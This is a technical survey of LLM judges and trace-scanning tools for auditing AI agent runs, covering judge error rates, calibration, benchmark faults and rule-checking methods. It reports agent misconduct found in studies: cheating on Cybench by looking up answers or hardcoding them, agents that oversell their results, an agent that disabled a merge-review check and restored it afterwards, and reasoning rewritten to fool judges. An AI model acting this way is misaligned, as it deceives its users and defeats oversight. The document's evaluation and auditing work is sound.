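| A3, sub-goals | Screenshots, checked for one sub-goal at a time | 78.1–83.7% |
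| AndroidArena | Text record of actions and screen elements | 79.0–88.2% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with the agent's actions marked | 80.1–90.6% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its elements and a summary of the steps | 82.8–89.3% |
| Simple judge | Up to 48 screenshots, with actions | 84.9–90.9% |

The simple judge was the best method on three of the five models and came within 1.2 percentage points of the best on the other two, so more elaborate procedures did not reliably help. A rubric may still be worth using for the extra information it gives, but these results give no reason to expect it to make pass-or-fail judgments more accurate. Apart from the two weak A3 methods, accuracy varied much more between models than between methods.

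Accuracy doesn't show whether a judge tends to pass failed runs or fail successful ones. Here the "true cases" are successful runs, so *s* is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and *f* is the share of failed runs that it passes. The published figures are enough to calculate both, along with the pass rate each judge would report for the 931 runs, whose true pass rate is 53%.

| Judge | *s* | *f* | Reported pass rate |
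|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge with Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 15% | 58% |
| SPA-Bench with Qwen2.5-VL | 98% | 40% | 71% |
| A3, final state, with GPT-5-mini | 62% | 7% | 36% |

The last two judges have similar accuracy, at 80.1% and 76.4%, yet one reports nearly twice the pass rate of the other for the same runs. Even the most accurate judge in the study adds five points to the pass rate.

Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the traces that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, in 30 of these 48 traces the judges had marked a successful run as a failure, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed a task that the agent had completed earlier. With Qwen, in 71 of 78 the judges had marked a failed run as a success, typically because they overlooked a condition in the task or accepted a partial result. A permissive judge is the greater danger in the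 airline run, because it would find a cancellation, a refund and the customer's consent, but could easily miss the condition that the booking had to be refundable.

These errors affect comparisons between agents. The benchmark has 24 combinations of agent and task source, and the choice of judge moved some by up to 13 places in the ranking. Judges with a higher F1 ranked the agents more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.90 across the 30 judges), but precision alone did not predict ranking accuracy. A judge can get high precision by passing only the obvious successes, and it will then underrate agents whose successes look unusual.

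### A judge that can inspect the environment

A judge that only reads the trace is limited to what it contains. The judge can instead be an agent, with tools to open the files, query the database or look at the screen that the run left behind. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 516 traces from 155 tasks in web search, data systems and office software. For the data and office tasks, they replayed the recorded actions to rebuild the state at the end of the run, then let the judge explore it.

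Tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The model still matters, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 by reading alone, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools. More reasoning was not a reliable substitute for inspection, as GPT-5-mini did best at its medium reasoning setting and DeepSeek did slightly worse with its reasoning mode on.

An F1 of 60 is poor on the file-system tasks, because a judge that passed every trace would score 62. The error rates for these tasks imply that 58 of the 129 traces were successes, so that judge would have a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 45%. GPT-5-mini scored 60.4 by reading, slightly below this baseline, and 67.5 with tools.

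Inspection also did not always reduce false positives, the failed runs that a judge passes, which worry auditors most. In the spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5-mini's false-positive rate fell from 37% to 9%. But in the file-system tasks, DeepSeek passed about half of the failed runs with or without tools, and its gain came from recognising more successful runs. On the deeper search tasks, its false-positive rate rose from 21% to 36%.

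Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors in the file-system tasks came after it had gathered evidence. Shi and colleagues found that it misread a tool's output in 56% of these errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 37%. In one case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but the agent had left one copy of each outside. The judge compared the files, found the copies, considered the correct reading of the task, and then accepted the agent's reading as "defensible". In another, the judge established that a required file did not exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Either the judge ran out of room for its answer or the software extracted the wrong part of it. Evaluators should therefore keep the judge's full output, not just the verdict.

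In the airline case, a judge with access to the booking system could confirm that B is cancelled, A is still active and $480 has been paid out. The judge should have read-only access, because a judge that can issue refunds can also change the evidence. This approach also requires that the environment still exists or that somebody can rebuild it. Shi and colleagues chose office tasks whose final state was the same on every replay, but many real systems would not replay so consistently.

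### Errors that judges repeat

When a judge compares two answers, their order can change the verdict. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, measures this without human labels. The method damages a copy of a good answer, for example by removing sentences or altering numbers, so the better answer is known in advance. The judge then sees the pair in both orders. KC tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with ten good answers in each of four languages. In English, it chose the better answer 81.5% of the time but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the pairs. The better answer won only 7 percentage points more often when it came first, because reversals in the two directions largely cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed most of them. Judging each pair in both orders, and treating a changed verdict as undecided, exposes the problem but requires twice as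 many judgments.

Length can also mislead a judge. KC padded some answers with repeated sentences, and the judge preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). These samples show that the error occurs but are too small to estimate its frequency reliably.

*BabelJudge* also defines nine ways to damage a correct trace, including inserting a call to a tool that does not exist, changing an argument, and padding the run with repeated steps. KC publishes no results for these tests, so they do not yet show how often judges miss an invented call or a wrong argument. The error in the airline run is a wrong argument, since the call at step 6 is valid except that it names booking B. Ordinary software can help catch both kinds of error by checking every call against the list of available tools and comparing the booking in the cancellation call with the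 fare class returned at step 3.

The agent's own account of a run may also mislead the judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only the agent's written reasoning in 800 web runs, keeping the actions and results fixed, and found that judges then marked more failed runs as successful. Warnings in the prompt reduced this effect but did not remove it.

A judge deciding whether the agent succeeded seems to lose little accuracy when it isn't shown the agent's reasoning. In an experiment with three screenshots per run, Wang, Gu and colleagues found that adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen's unchanged. A judge looking for deliberate misconduct may need the reasoning, because it may contain the only sign of intent. Even without the reasoning, the airline's judge could still be misled, because the agent also calls B "your refundable booking" in its message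 to the customer at step 5. The judge has to check that statement against the tool result.

### Correcting a pass rate

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can correct the pass rate it reports. Let *p* be the true pass rate and *o* the observed one. With *s* and *f* as above,

*o* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges in the same way. Suppose a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 passes 60% of an agent's runs. The true pass rate is then (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 57%.

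The correction is small here, but its size depends on how often the agent succeeds. The same judge would report 41% for an agent that succeeds in 30% of runs, and 83% for one that succeeds in 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates agents whose real pass rate is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), which is 67% for this judge, and underrates those above it. The reported difference between two agents is the real difference multiplied by *s* − *f*, so a real gap of 10 points appears as 7.

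In practice, evaluators have to estimate *s* and *f* from runs that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. With *n* judged runs, *m*₁ labelled successes and *m*₀ labelled failures, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

With 1,000 judged runs and 100 labelled runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the 57% above is about 49% to 65%. Judging more runs is easy but shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set, about ten runs of each kind, and then putting the remaining effort into whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

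The correction fails with very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge of film and product recommendations. For the film data, one of the two error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The formula is also unstable when *s* and *f* are close, because it divides by their difference. If *s* = *f*, the judge passes successes and failures equally often, so no correction can extract information from its verdicts.

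The problem is more serious when comparing agents, because a judge may make more errors on one agent than on another. In the table, agent X succeeds in 50% of its runs and agent Y in 55%. The judge passes 90% of the successful runs of both agents. But X's failed runs look more convincing, perhaps because they end with confident reports, so the judge passes 20% of them and only 8% of Y's.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
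|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 55.0% | 53.1% |
| Corrected with each agent's own *f* | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Corrected with the average, *f* = 0.14 | 53.9% | 51.4% |

The judge ranks the worse agent first. Correcting each agent's score with its own error rate restores the right order, but using a shared error rate leaves the order reversed and widens the gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses the problem in general and warns that shared calibration can give a comparison the wrong sign. Separate calibration requires more human labels. With 1,000 judged runs and 200 labelled ones per agent, the five-point difference between X and Y would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the comparison should be reported as inconclusive.

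### The case for judges, and who checks them

Despite these errors, a language model judge is often better than the alternatives. A program that checks the final state has to be engineered separately for every task, and it tests only what its author thought of. These programs also make mistakes. On a set of phone tasks with built-in checkers, Wang, Gu and colleagues found that the checkers agreed with human labels 94.6% of the time, while a GPT-5-mini judge agreed 92.2% of the time. Many open-ended tasks, such as writing a research summary, have no single correct final state for a program to check.

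The other argument for using a model as the judge is its low cost. The human labels for OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 hours. The most expensive judge labelled all 305 tasks for about $250, or 82 cents each, and the small GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest reasoning setting did so for $15, with lower agreement. At these prices, an organisation can judge every run or scan a whole store of traces. It can also use judges to select runs for training, although their errors then pass into the training data.

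People can check a model judge without reading every trace, because they only need to read a sample large enough to estimate *s* and *f*. This answers the standard objection that the judge would need another model to check it, and so on without end. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* responds to a version of this objection by noting that its judge is anchored to human labels and does not replace them.

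This is a good reply as long as the human labels are sound. Pairs of annotators in MobileJudgeBench initially disagreed on more than one run in ten, so human labels contain errors too. Annotators should also work without seeing the judge's verdict. The labelling form in the recommendation study displayed the verdict, which pulls annotators towards agreeing with it and makes the judge look better than it is. OSWorld-Pro's reviewers, by contrast, labelled each run before they saw anyone else's answers.

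Evaluators should report both kinds of error, not just the net effect. The judge in the recommendation study wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16. These errors partly offset each other, so together they moved the overall rate by only four points, but they may not offset each other when the mix of runs changes. The labels also go out of date. If the airline replaces its agent with one that writes more persuasive closing messages, the old value of *f* no longer applies, and somebody has to read a new sample of failed runs alongside the fare rules and database results.

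## Auditing a large store of runs: searching for behaviours and checking rules

An organisation with thousands of stored traces can use an LLM judge to scan them all. It has to decide what the judge should look for, how many runs people should read to test the judge, and what conclusions the flags support.

### From a question to a tested scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure based on evaluators' current practice. Its worked example uses runs on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must find a hidden string. Models had scored lower than expected, and the evaluators wanted to know whether the scores reflected the models' ability.

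| Step | What the auditor does | In the Cybench example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Decides what question the traces should answer | Can we trust the low scores? |
| 2. Prepare the data | Removes incomplete runs, standardises formats, adds scores | 1,247 traces from four models |
| 3. Explore | Reads traces and tries simple searches | Some agents decline to take key steps |
| 4. Refine the question | Names signs that a scanner can detect | Open refusals and evasion of the task |
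| 5. Develop the scanner | Writes a rubric, tries it on a few traces, revises it | Four categories of refusal |
| 6. Validate | Compares the scanner with human labels | 400 labelled samples |
| 7. Use the results | Acts on the flags or analyses them statistically | Refusals counted for each model |

The third step is worth doing because the evaluators in the example learned there what to look for. They read low-scoring runs and saw agents call a step "too dangerous" or stop halfway. A text search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" then found a few refusals, but models also worded refusals in many other ways. Text search works better on fixed strings, such as the error message "command not found". A text search would not find the airline run, because the report at step 8 uses the same words as a true report of success.

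Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some traces at random and choosing others for a specific reason. For example, a successful run with very few steps may contain a forbidden shortcut, and a run that ended near its step limit may be a sign of a broken tool.

The refusal scanner distinguishes agents that try the task, agents that refuse at first but then make progress, agents that avoid the task without saying so, and agents that never attempt it. It has to read the whole trace, since an agent that refuses early may comply later. In early trials the scanner sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading it, so the evaluators clarified the scanner's job in the prompt. Dubois and colleagues also advise asking a scanner for its explanation before its verdict, and for the numbers of the messages it relies on, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there.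 On the airline run, a useful flag would cite step 3, where the database lists B as non-refundable, and step 5, where the agent calls it refundable, so that a reviewer could check both entries quickly.

To validate the scanner, people label a sample that includes every category, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers. In the example, one researcher did the labelling because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. The scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 on whether the agent refused, and chose the right category in 99.0% of cases. It isn't clear which model produced these scores, since the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner and then reports results for Claude Sonnet 4. This matters because Dubois and colleagues say evaluators should validate a scanner again whenever they change its model.

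The researchers also noticed agents that abandoned a task and claimed it was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal, then checked the new scanner against the same validation set. Such a score is likely to be too high, because the researchers had already used the set to revise the rubric. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on traces not used to write the rubric. The new definition could also count an agent as refusing when it correctly reports that a task is unsolvable.

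### Searching for rare harm and estimating how common it is

Suppose a store contains 10,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. A scanner with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01 flags 9 of the harmful runs and 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 harmless ones. Its precision is 9/109, or about 8%.

That is good enough for a search, where a miss is worse than a false flag because nobody will look at the missed run. An auditor can combine several reviewers to get fewer misses but more false flags. The table shows this trade-off for three hypothetical reviewer models that make errors independently, each with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05.

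| Flag a run if | *s* | *f* | Harmful runs found, of 10 | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% | 9.9 | 1,425 |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% | 9.0 | 72 |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% | 5.1 | 1 |

At five minutes per run, the first option takes about 120 hours of reading and the second about seven. The first finds roughly one more harmful run, which may be worth the extra reading if that run deleted a customer database. Real language models often miss the same things, so combining them would help less than the table suggests.

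Estimating how common the harm is requires calibration. The first scanner flagged 1.09% of the runs, and the formula for correcting pass rates gives the true rate of 0.1% if the evaluator knows that the false-positive rate *f* is exactly 0.01. If the evaluator measured *f* as 0.009, the formula would give 0.21%, and if they measured it as 0.011, the result would be negative. Measuring *f* to within 0.001 would take about 38,000 labelled harmless runs, which is more than the store contains.

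A better method is to read all 109 flagged runs, count the nine true cases and divide by the sensitivity *s*, which gives 9 / 0.9 = 10 cases. This doesn't need *f*, but it still needs a good estimate of *s*, which is hard to get by random sampling when the behaviour is rare.

The *rule of three* shows why. Suppose reviewers read *n* randomly chosen runs, judge all of them correctly, and find no case. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

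*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. If the readers recognise only 60% of cases, the bound rises to 3 / (0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%.

A bound of 1% is weak in a store where 0.1% of runs are harmful. A random sample of 300 would miss all ten harmful runs about 74% of the time. The same problem applies to the 9,891 runs that the scanner did not flag. If reviewers read 300 of them and find no harmful ones, as many as 99 harmful runs could remain, so they would know only that the scanner's sensitivity is at least 9 / (9 + 99), or about 8%.

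Evaluators therefore need known cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding synthetic ones, or first running a broader scanner and labelling what it finds. Someone who suspects cheating by web search could start with every run that used the internet. An airline could add variants of the invented run to its traces and count how many the scanner flags. This would measure the scanner's sensitivity to misread fares, but would give little evidence of whether it catches refunds that a persistent customer talked the agent into.

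### Faults in a benchmark's own tasks

When Kirgis and colleagues searched the airline part of τ-bench for faulty tasks, they were concerned with its effect on *pass^5*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. This is a demanding measure. An agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts at every task scores only 0.8⁵, or 33%. If an agent has succeeded in *c* of *n* recorded attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

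C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5)

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *n*. The result is the share of all possible sets of five in which every attempt succeeded.

The team first looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Both patterns suggest that the task is faulty. The team used these cases to write a rubric, then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the traces of failed runs, the airline's rules and the answer key. The models classified each failure as the fault of either the agent or the benchmark. People then checked the tasks by hand.

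Of the 25 tasks they judged faulty, nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's rules, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, a tool or the grading. One answer key required the agent to cancel a basic economy booking that met none of the conditions for cancellation, so an agent that followed the rules would fail the task. The forbidden cancellation at step 6 of the invented run is the kind of action this key would mark as correct.

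Removing the faulty half of the tasks raised average pass^5 across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty half must therefore have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%, which means agents almost never passed those tasks five times in a row.

The rubric dismissed every run that the benchmark had marked as a success, so it could find tasks that wrongly failed agents but not tasks that wrongly passed them. Some of the remaining 40.0% may therefore be undeserved.

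The next table treats the team's manual labels as ground truth. It also includes a separate manual review by Amazon researchers, which Kirgis and colleagues found only after finishing their own.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's manual review | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The models missed very few faults but also flagged nine to twelve sound tasks each. That is acceptable for a first pass, but relying on GPT-5 alone would have meant discarding 70% of the benchmark. The human labels may also favour the models, because the team did its manual check after the automated one. Amazon's review is better evidence. The two manual reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, so the finding that about half are faulty looks reliable.

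### Cheating on evaluations

Faulty tasks made τ-bench scores too low. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was concerned that cheating had inflated scores on other benchmarks, but it had too many traces to read by hand.

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI describes the scanner it built. Three models each read a trace using a rubric, along with the original score and the intended solution. The rubric lists known ways to cheat on the benchmark, gives examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and has a category for anything else. Each model returns the categories that apply, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI averages the confidences and reports cases where the average is at least 5.

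Averaging the reviewers' confidences makes the results more stable, but a reviewer that is right can be outweighed by the others. For example, confidences of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7, which is below the threshold. Missing such a run may be acceptable when reporting how often agents cheat, but someone searching for a rare and serious act should also read the runs in which only one reviewer was confident.

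Staff validated the scanner by reading its flags and revising the rubric. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, they began with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one, then narrowed the rubric to remove false positives. Where the three models disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule. Seeing the intended solutions helped the reviewers considerably, because they had been flagging legitimate answers to tasks that hide their strings in unusual places. CAISI's accounts of the method don't give the finished scanner's sensitivity or precision, so its detections don't show how much cheating it missed.

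Kirgis and colleagues summarise some of CAISI's findings. Agents working on Cybench looked up online write-ups that contained the exact strings they were supposed to discover. Other agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs or exploited bugs in the scoring. CAISI's reviewers separately mark cases where cheating led directly to a successful solution, which helps to estimate its effect on scores. Kirgis and colleagues point out that cheating does little to inflate scores if nearly all of it occurs in runs that fail anyway.

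Some of this behaviour did not break any stated rule. CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench answers online. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with known vulnerabilities, its rule was too strict. It banned all additional information, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code, so a reviewer applying it literally would flag reasonable work. After CAISI rewrote the rules, its scanner produced fewer false positives. An audit for cheating therefore partly tests whether the instructions were clear.

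The search also led CAISI to change how it runs evaluations. Staff read traces that other evaluators had published and discovered that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with internet access while others ran it without. CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline and to limit internet access in cybersecurity evaluations to software installation and approved sites.

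### Misconduct by coding agents in real use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for reading traces, examines about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work rather than for benchmark tasks written by evaluators. More than half of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest came from Transluce.

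The study looked for two behaviours. *Overselling* means the agent gives the user a materially better picture of the work than the trace supports, for instance by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. *Monitor evasion* means the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. Transluce called a case severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences serious.

In one severe case, an agent removed a project's requirement that a reviewer approve merges into the main branch, merged code, and then restored the requirement. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. The agent had told the user only that it was merging. In another case, the tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice each time and saved these choices as the user's decisions.

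Transluce drafted its rubrics with Claude Fable and tried them on 100 randomly chosen runs. Staff spot-checked the severe flags and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against each severe flag and decided whether the flag should stand. Staff then reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

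| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Transluce's conclusion applies the severe rates from SWE-chat to all the sessions. Combining the two sets gives about 1.1% for each behaviour.

The validation focused on removing false alarms from the severe cases. The rubrics also required strong evidence for the judge to call a case severe, so the severe rates are more likely to be too low than too high. The broader rates, such as the 34.7%, have less support because Transluce gives no precision or sensitivity for them.

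The rate of evasion also depends heavily on the type of session. One developer accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that person's sessions had explicit review rules for the agent to break. Evasion cannot occur in a session without a required check, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than the rate Transluce reports. Transluce also warns against using the data to rank models, because different models worked on different sessions.

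The airline agent's report at step 8 would count under the overselling rubric, since the database result at step 3 contradicts it. But the case would probably not qualify as severe, because the rubric makes an exception for agents that believe a false claim after misreading evidence. Someone who looked only at severe cases would miss the $480 and the lost seat. The exception makes sense in a study of misconduct, but an airline that wants to find costly errors would need a different rubric.

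### Checking a rule written after the run

An organisation may adopt a new rule and want to know whether past runs complied with it. For example, after a few bad refunds, the airline might decide that agents need a supervisor's approval for any refund above $400. The agents can't be blamed for breaking a rule that didn't exist, but the airline can learn how often such refunds come up. The obvious method is to have a model reread every trace for each new rule.

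*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar et al., 2026) proposes reading each trace only once. A *writer* model turns the trace into a *ledger*, a factual account of what the agent did, without seeing any rule or giving a verdict. Later, a *reader* model receives a rule and the ledger, but not the trace, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The ledgers that worked best were chronological narratives with a target length of about 1,100 tokens (words or word fragments). For the airline run, a good ledger would record that the agent retrieved a refundable booking A and a non-refundable booking B, told the customer that B was refundable, cancelled B and refunded $480.

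Let *c*_W be the number of tokens needed to write the ledger, *c*_L the number needed to check one rule against it, and *c*_T the number needed to check one rule against the full trace. For *k* rules, the ledger costs *c*_W + *kc*_L and rereading costs *kc*_T. The ledger is therefore cheaper once

*k* > *c*_W / (*c*_T − *c*_L)

Nagarajan and colleagues measured token use on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents complete a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned one. Checking one rule took about 30,100 tokens with the full trace and 2,100 with the ledger. Their total for one ledger check implies that writing the ledger took about 31,900 more. Each ledger check saves about 28,000 tokens, so using the ledger takes fewer tokens overall from the second rule onwards (31.9 / 28.0 = 1.14).

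| Rules checked | Tokens with a ledger | Tokens with rereading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,000 | 30,100 |
| 2 | 36,100 | 60,200 |
| 8 | 48,700 | 240,800 |

With eight rules, the ledger uses about a fifth as many tokens as rereading. On τ-bench, where traces are much shorter, checking seven rules with ledgers takes a little under half as many tokens as rereading. These savings assume that rules arrive one at a time. When the team put ten rules into one request, rereading was about as accurate as using ledgers and took a similar number of tokens, so an organisation that already knows all its rules has little reason to use ledgers.

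To compare accuracy, Nagarajan and colleagues used the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating trace gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counted as half. A perfect reader scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Scripts computed the correct verdicts from the tool results, so the AUC did not depend on another model's judgment.

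On four rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, a model with 12 billion parameters averaged .777 when it read ledgers. It scored .706 when it reread the full traces, and a larger model with 31 billion parameters scored .713.

Most of that lead comes from one rule, the ban on emailing unmentioned recipients. On this rule the ledger reader scored .840 and the larger model .630, while on the other three they averaged .757 and .741. The larger model did better than the ledger reader on τ-bench rules that required counting orders or adding up payments, and on SHADE-Arena rules about a single action. The result doesn't show that a small model with ledgers is generally better than a large one with full traces.

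The comparison with the same small model is more convincing. The model was significantly more accurate reading ledgers than full traces on four of eight sets of rules, and the team detected no difference on the other four. This may be partly because the ledger's writer has already separated the agent's actions from the rest of the trace. When the small model had to list the relevant actions before judging a full trace, the ledger no longer had a significant advantage. But the model would have to make that list again for every rule.

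Even the best of these readers can only narrow the search. At a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of compliant traces, the ledger reader caught 60% of the violations of the four combined rules, compared with 45% for the larger model. In a store of 10,000 runs with ten violations, the ledger reader could flag about 1,000 runs, of which six would be violations.

Ledgers fail when the writer leaves out information that a later rule needs. On traces of agents operating computers, much of the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs, and the ledger reader scored .770, compared with .896 for the same model reading the full trace. The ledger reader also scored .127 lower on rules about what a message said, such as whether it revealed private information. In τ²-bench, customers can use tools too, and many ledgers did not record whether the customer or the agent had taken an action,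 which led to false accusations against the agent.

In the airline run, the writer might record the cancellation and the refund but not the fare class, which appears only in a tool result. Every later check on fares would then fail for that run. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep the original traces and to have a person read them before any decision with serious consequences. They did not test agents that try to mislead the writer.

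A simpler alternative is a script that lists every tool call and extracts email addresses, amounts and file names by fixed patterns. For rules about a single action on τ-bench, this *fixed extraction* scored .963, slightly above the .938 for ledgers, and used fewer tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the script, because for half of the traces only the script had the arguments of the agent's calls. On τ-bench rules that combined several actions, the script's output was nearly useless, scoring .496. It also did worse than ledgers on SHADE-Arena, whose records lack arguments altogether. A script could easily check the airline's $480 refund against a $400 limit, but it could not establish that the agent had misdescribed the booking, because it does not extract what the agent told the customer.

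### Filtering what the auditor reads

Auditors can also save tokens by having a language model read only selected parts of a trace. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, put a low-compute filter in front of an LLM auditor. They designed it as a run-time check but tested it mainly by replaying stored traces, so the results are also relevant to post-hoc audits.

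The filter uses fixed rules, some of which select a single action, such as a shell command that matches a pattern. Others select a sequence, such as access to sensitive data followed by a message to an outside address. The auditor reads each selected action with the recent part of the trace and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run. In the airline run, a rule that selects every refund would send step 7 to the auditor, along with the fare classes from step 3.

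A language model wrote and revised the filter rules and the auditor's instructions. After each round it saw examples of missed harmful runs and false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues kept a revision only if it increased

*J* = *s* − *f* − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀

where *C* is the average number of tokens per run and *C*₀ the number before any tuning. They then tested the result on 149 runs of simulated office work, 81 of them unsafe, from tasks that had played no part in the tuning.

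| | Every action audited | Tuned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

The filter reduces token use by 69% and halves the false alarms, but the auditor detects fewer unsafe runs. In a store with ten harmful runs among 10,000, auditing every action would find about eight of them and wrongly flag about 1,180 safe runs. With the filter, the auditor would find about seven and wrongly flag about 590. That trade-off could be reasonable when nobody has time to read 1,000 runs, but the false-alarm rates are uncertain because they are based on only eight and four false flags among 68 safe runs. In a separate validation set, the tuned filter flagged 24.2% of safe runs.

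Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the filtered version missed. In five, the filter had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were clicks in a web browser, which the trace recorded only by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

Zhang and colleagues also counted a detection whenever the safety system of the auditor's provider refused to process a trace with harmful content, even though the auditor had not judged the trace. Refusals account for 14 of the filtered version's 59 detections. Without them, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and that of full auditing as low as 64.2%. Anyone scanning a store should record refusals separately and have a person read those runs, because if the software treated a refusal as a clean result, some of the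 most harmful traces would pass without review.

A filter saves tokens from the first question, whereas a ledger saves tokens overall only after it has been used to check at least two rules, because writing it also takes tokens. But the filter's rules suit the kinds of harm its designers had in mind. If the airline later wants to check how agents describe fares, a filter that selects only payments and cancellations will miss the false statement at step 5 whenever no payment follows. The airline would have to write a new filter and run the auditor again, whereas it could immediately find the statement in a ledger that recorded it. With either method, the airline needs the original traces to find out what was missed.

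## Finding the step that caused a failure

Once a judge or a scanner has marked a run as failed, a developer who wants to repair the agent must find where the run went wrong. Doing this by hand is slow. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run and 62.5 hours in total.

The developer should first check that the task was sound, since about half the airline tasks in τ-bench were not. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests in an isolated environment before deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the judge agreed with human labels at a *kappa* of 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human annotators agreed with each other at 0.929. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

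### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers define the decisive step in two main ways. In the first definition, which goes back to the 2025 benchmark Who&When, it is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use the second, in which it is the earliest step after which every continuation fails:

*t*\* = min { *t* : every continuation of the trace up to and including step *t* fails }

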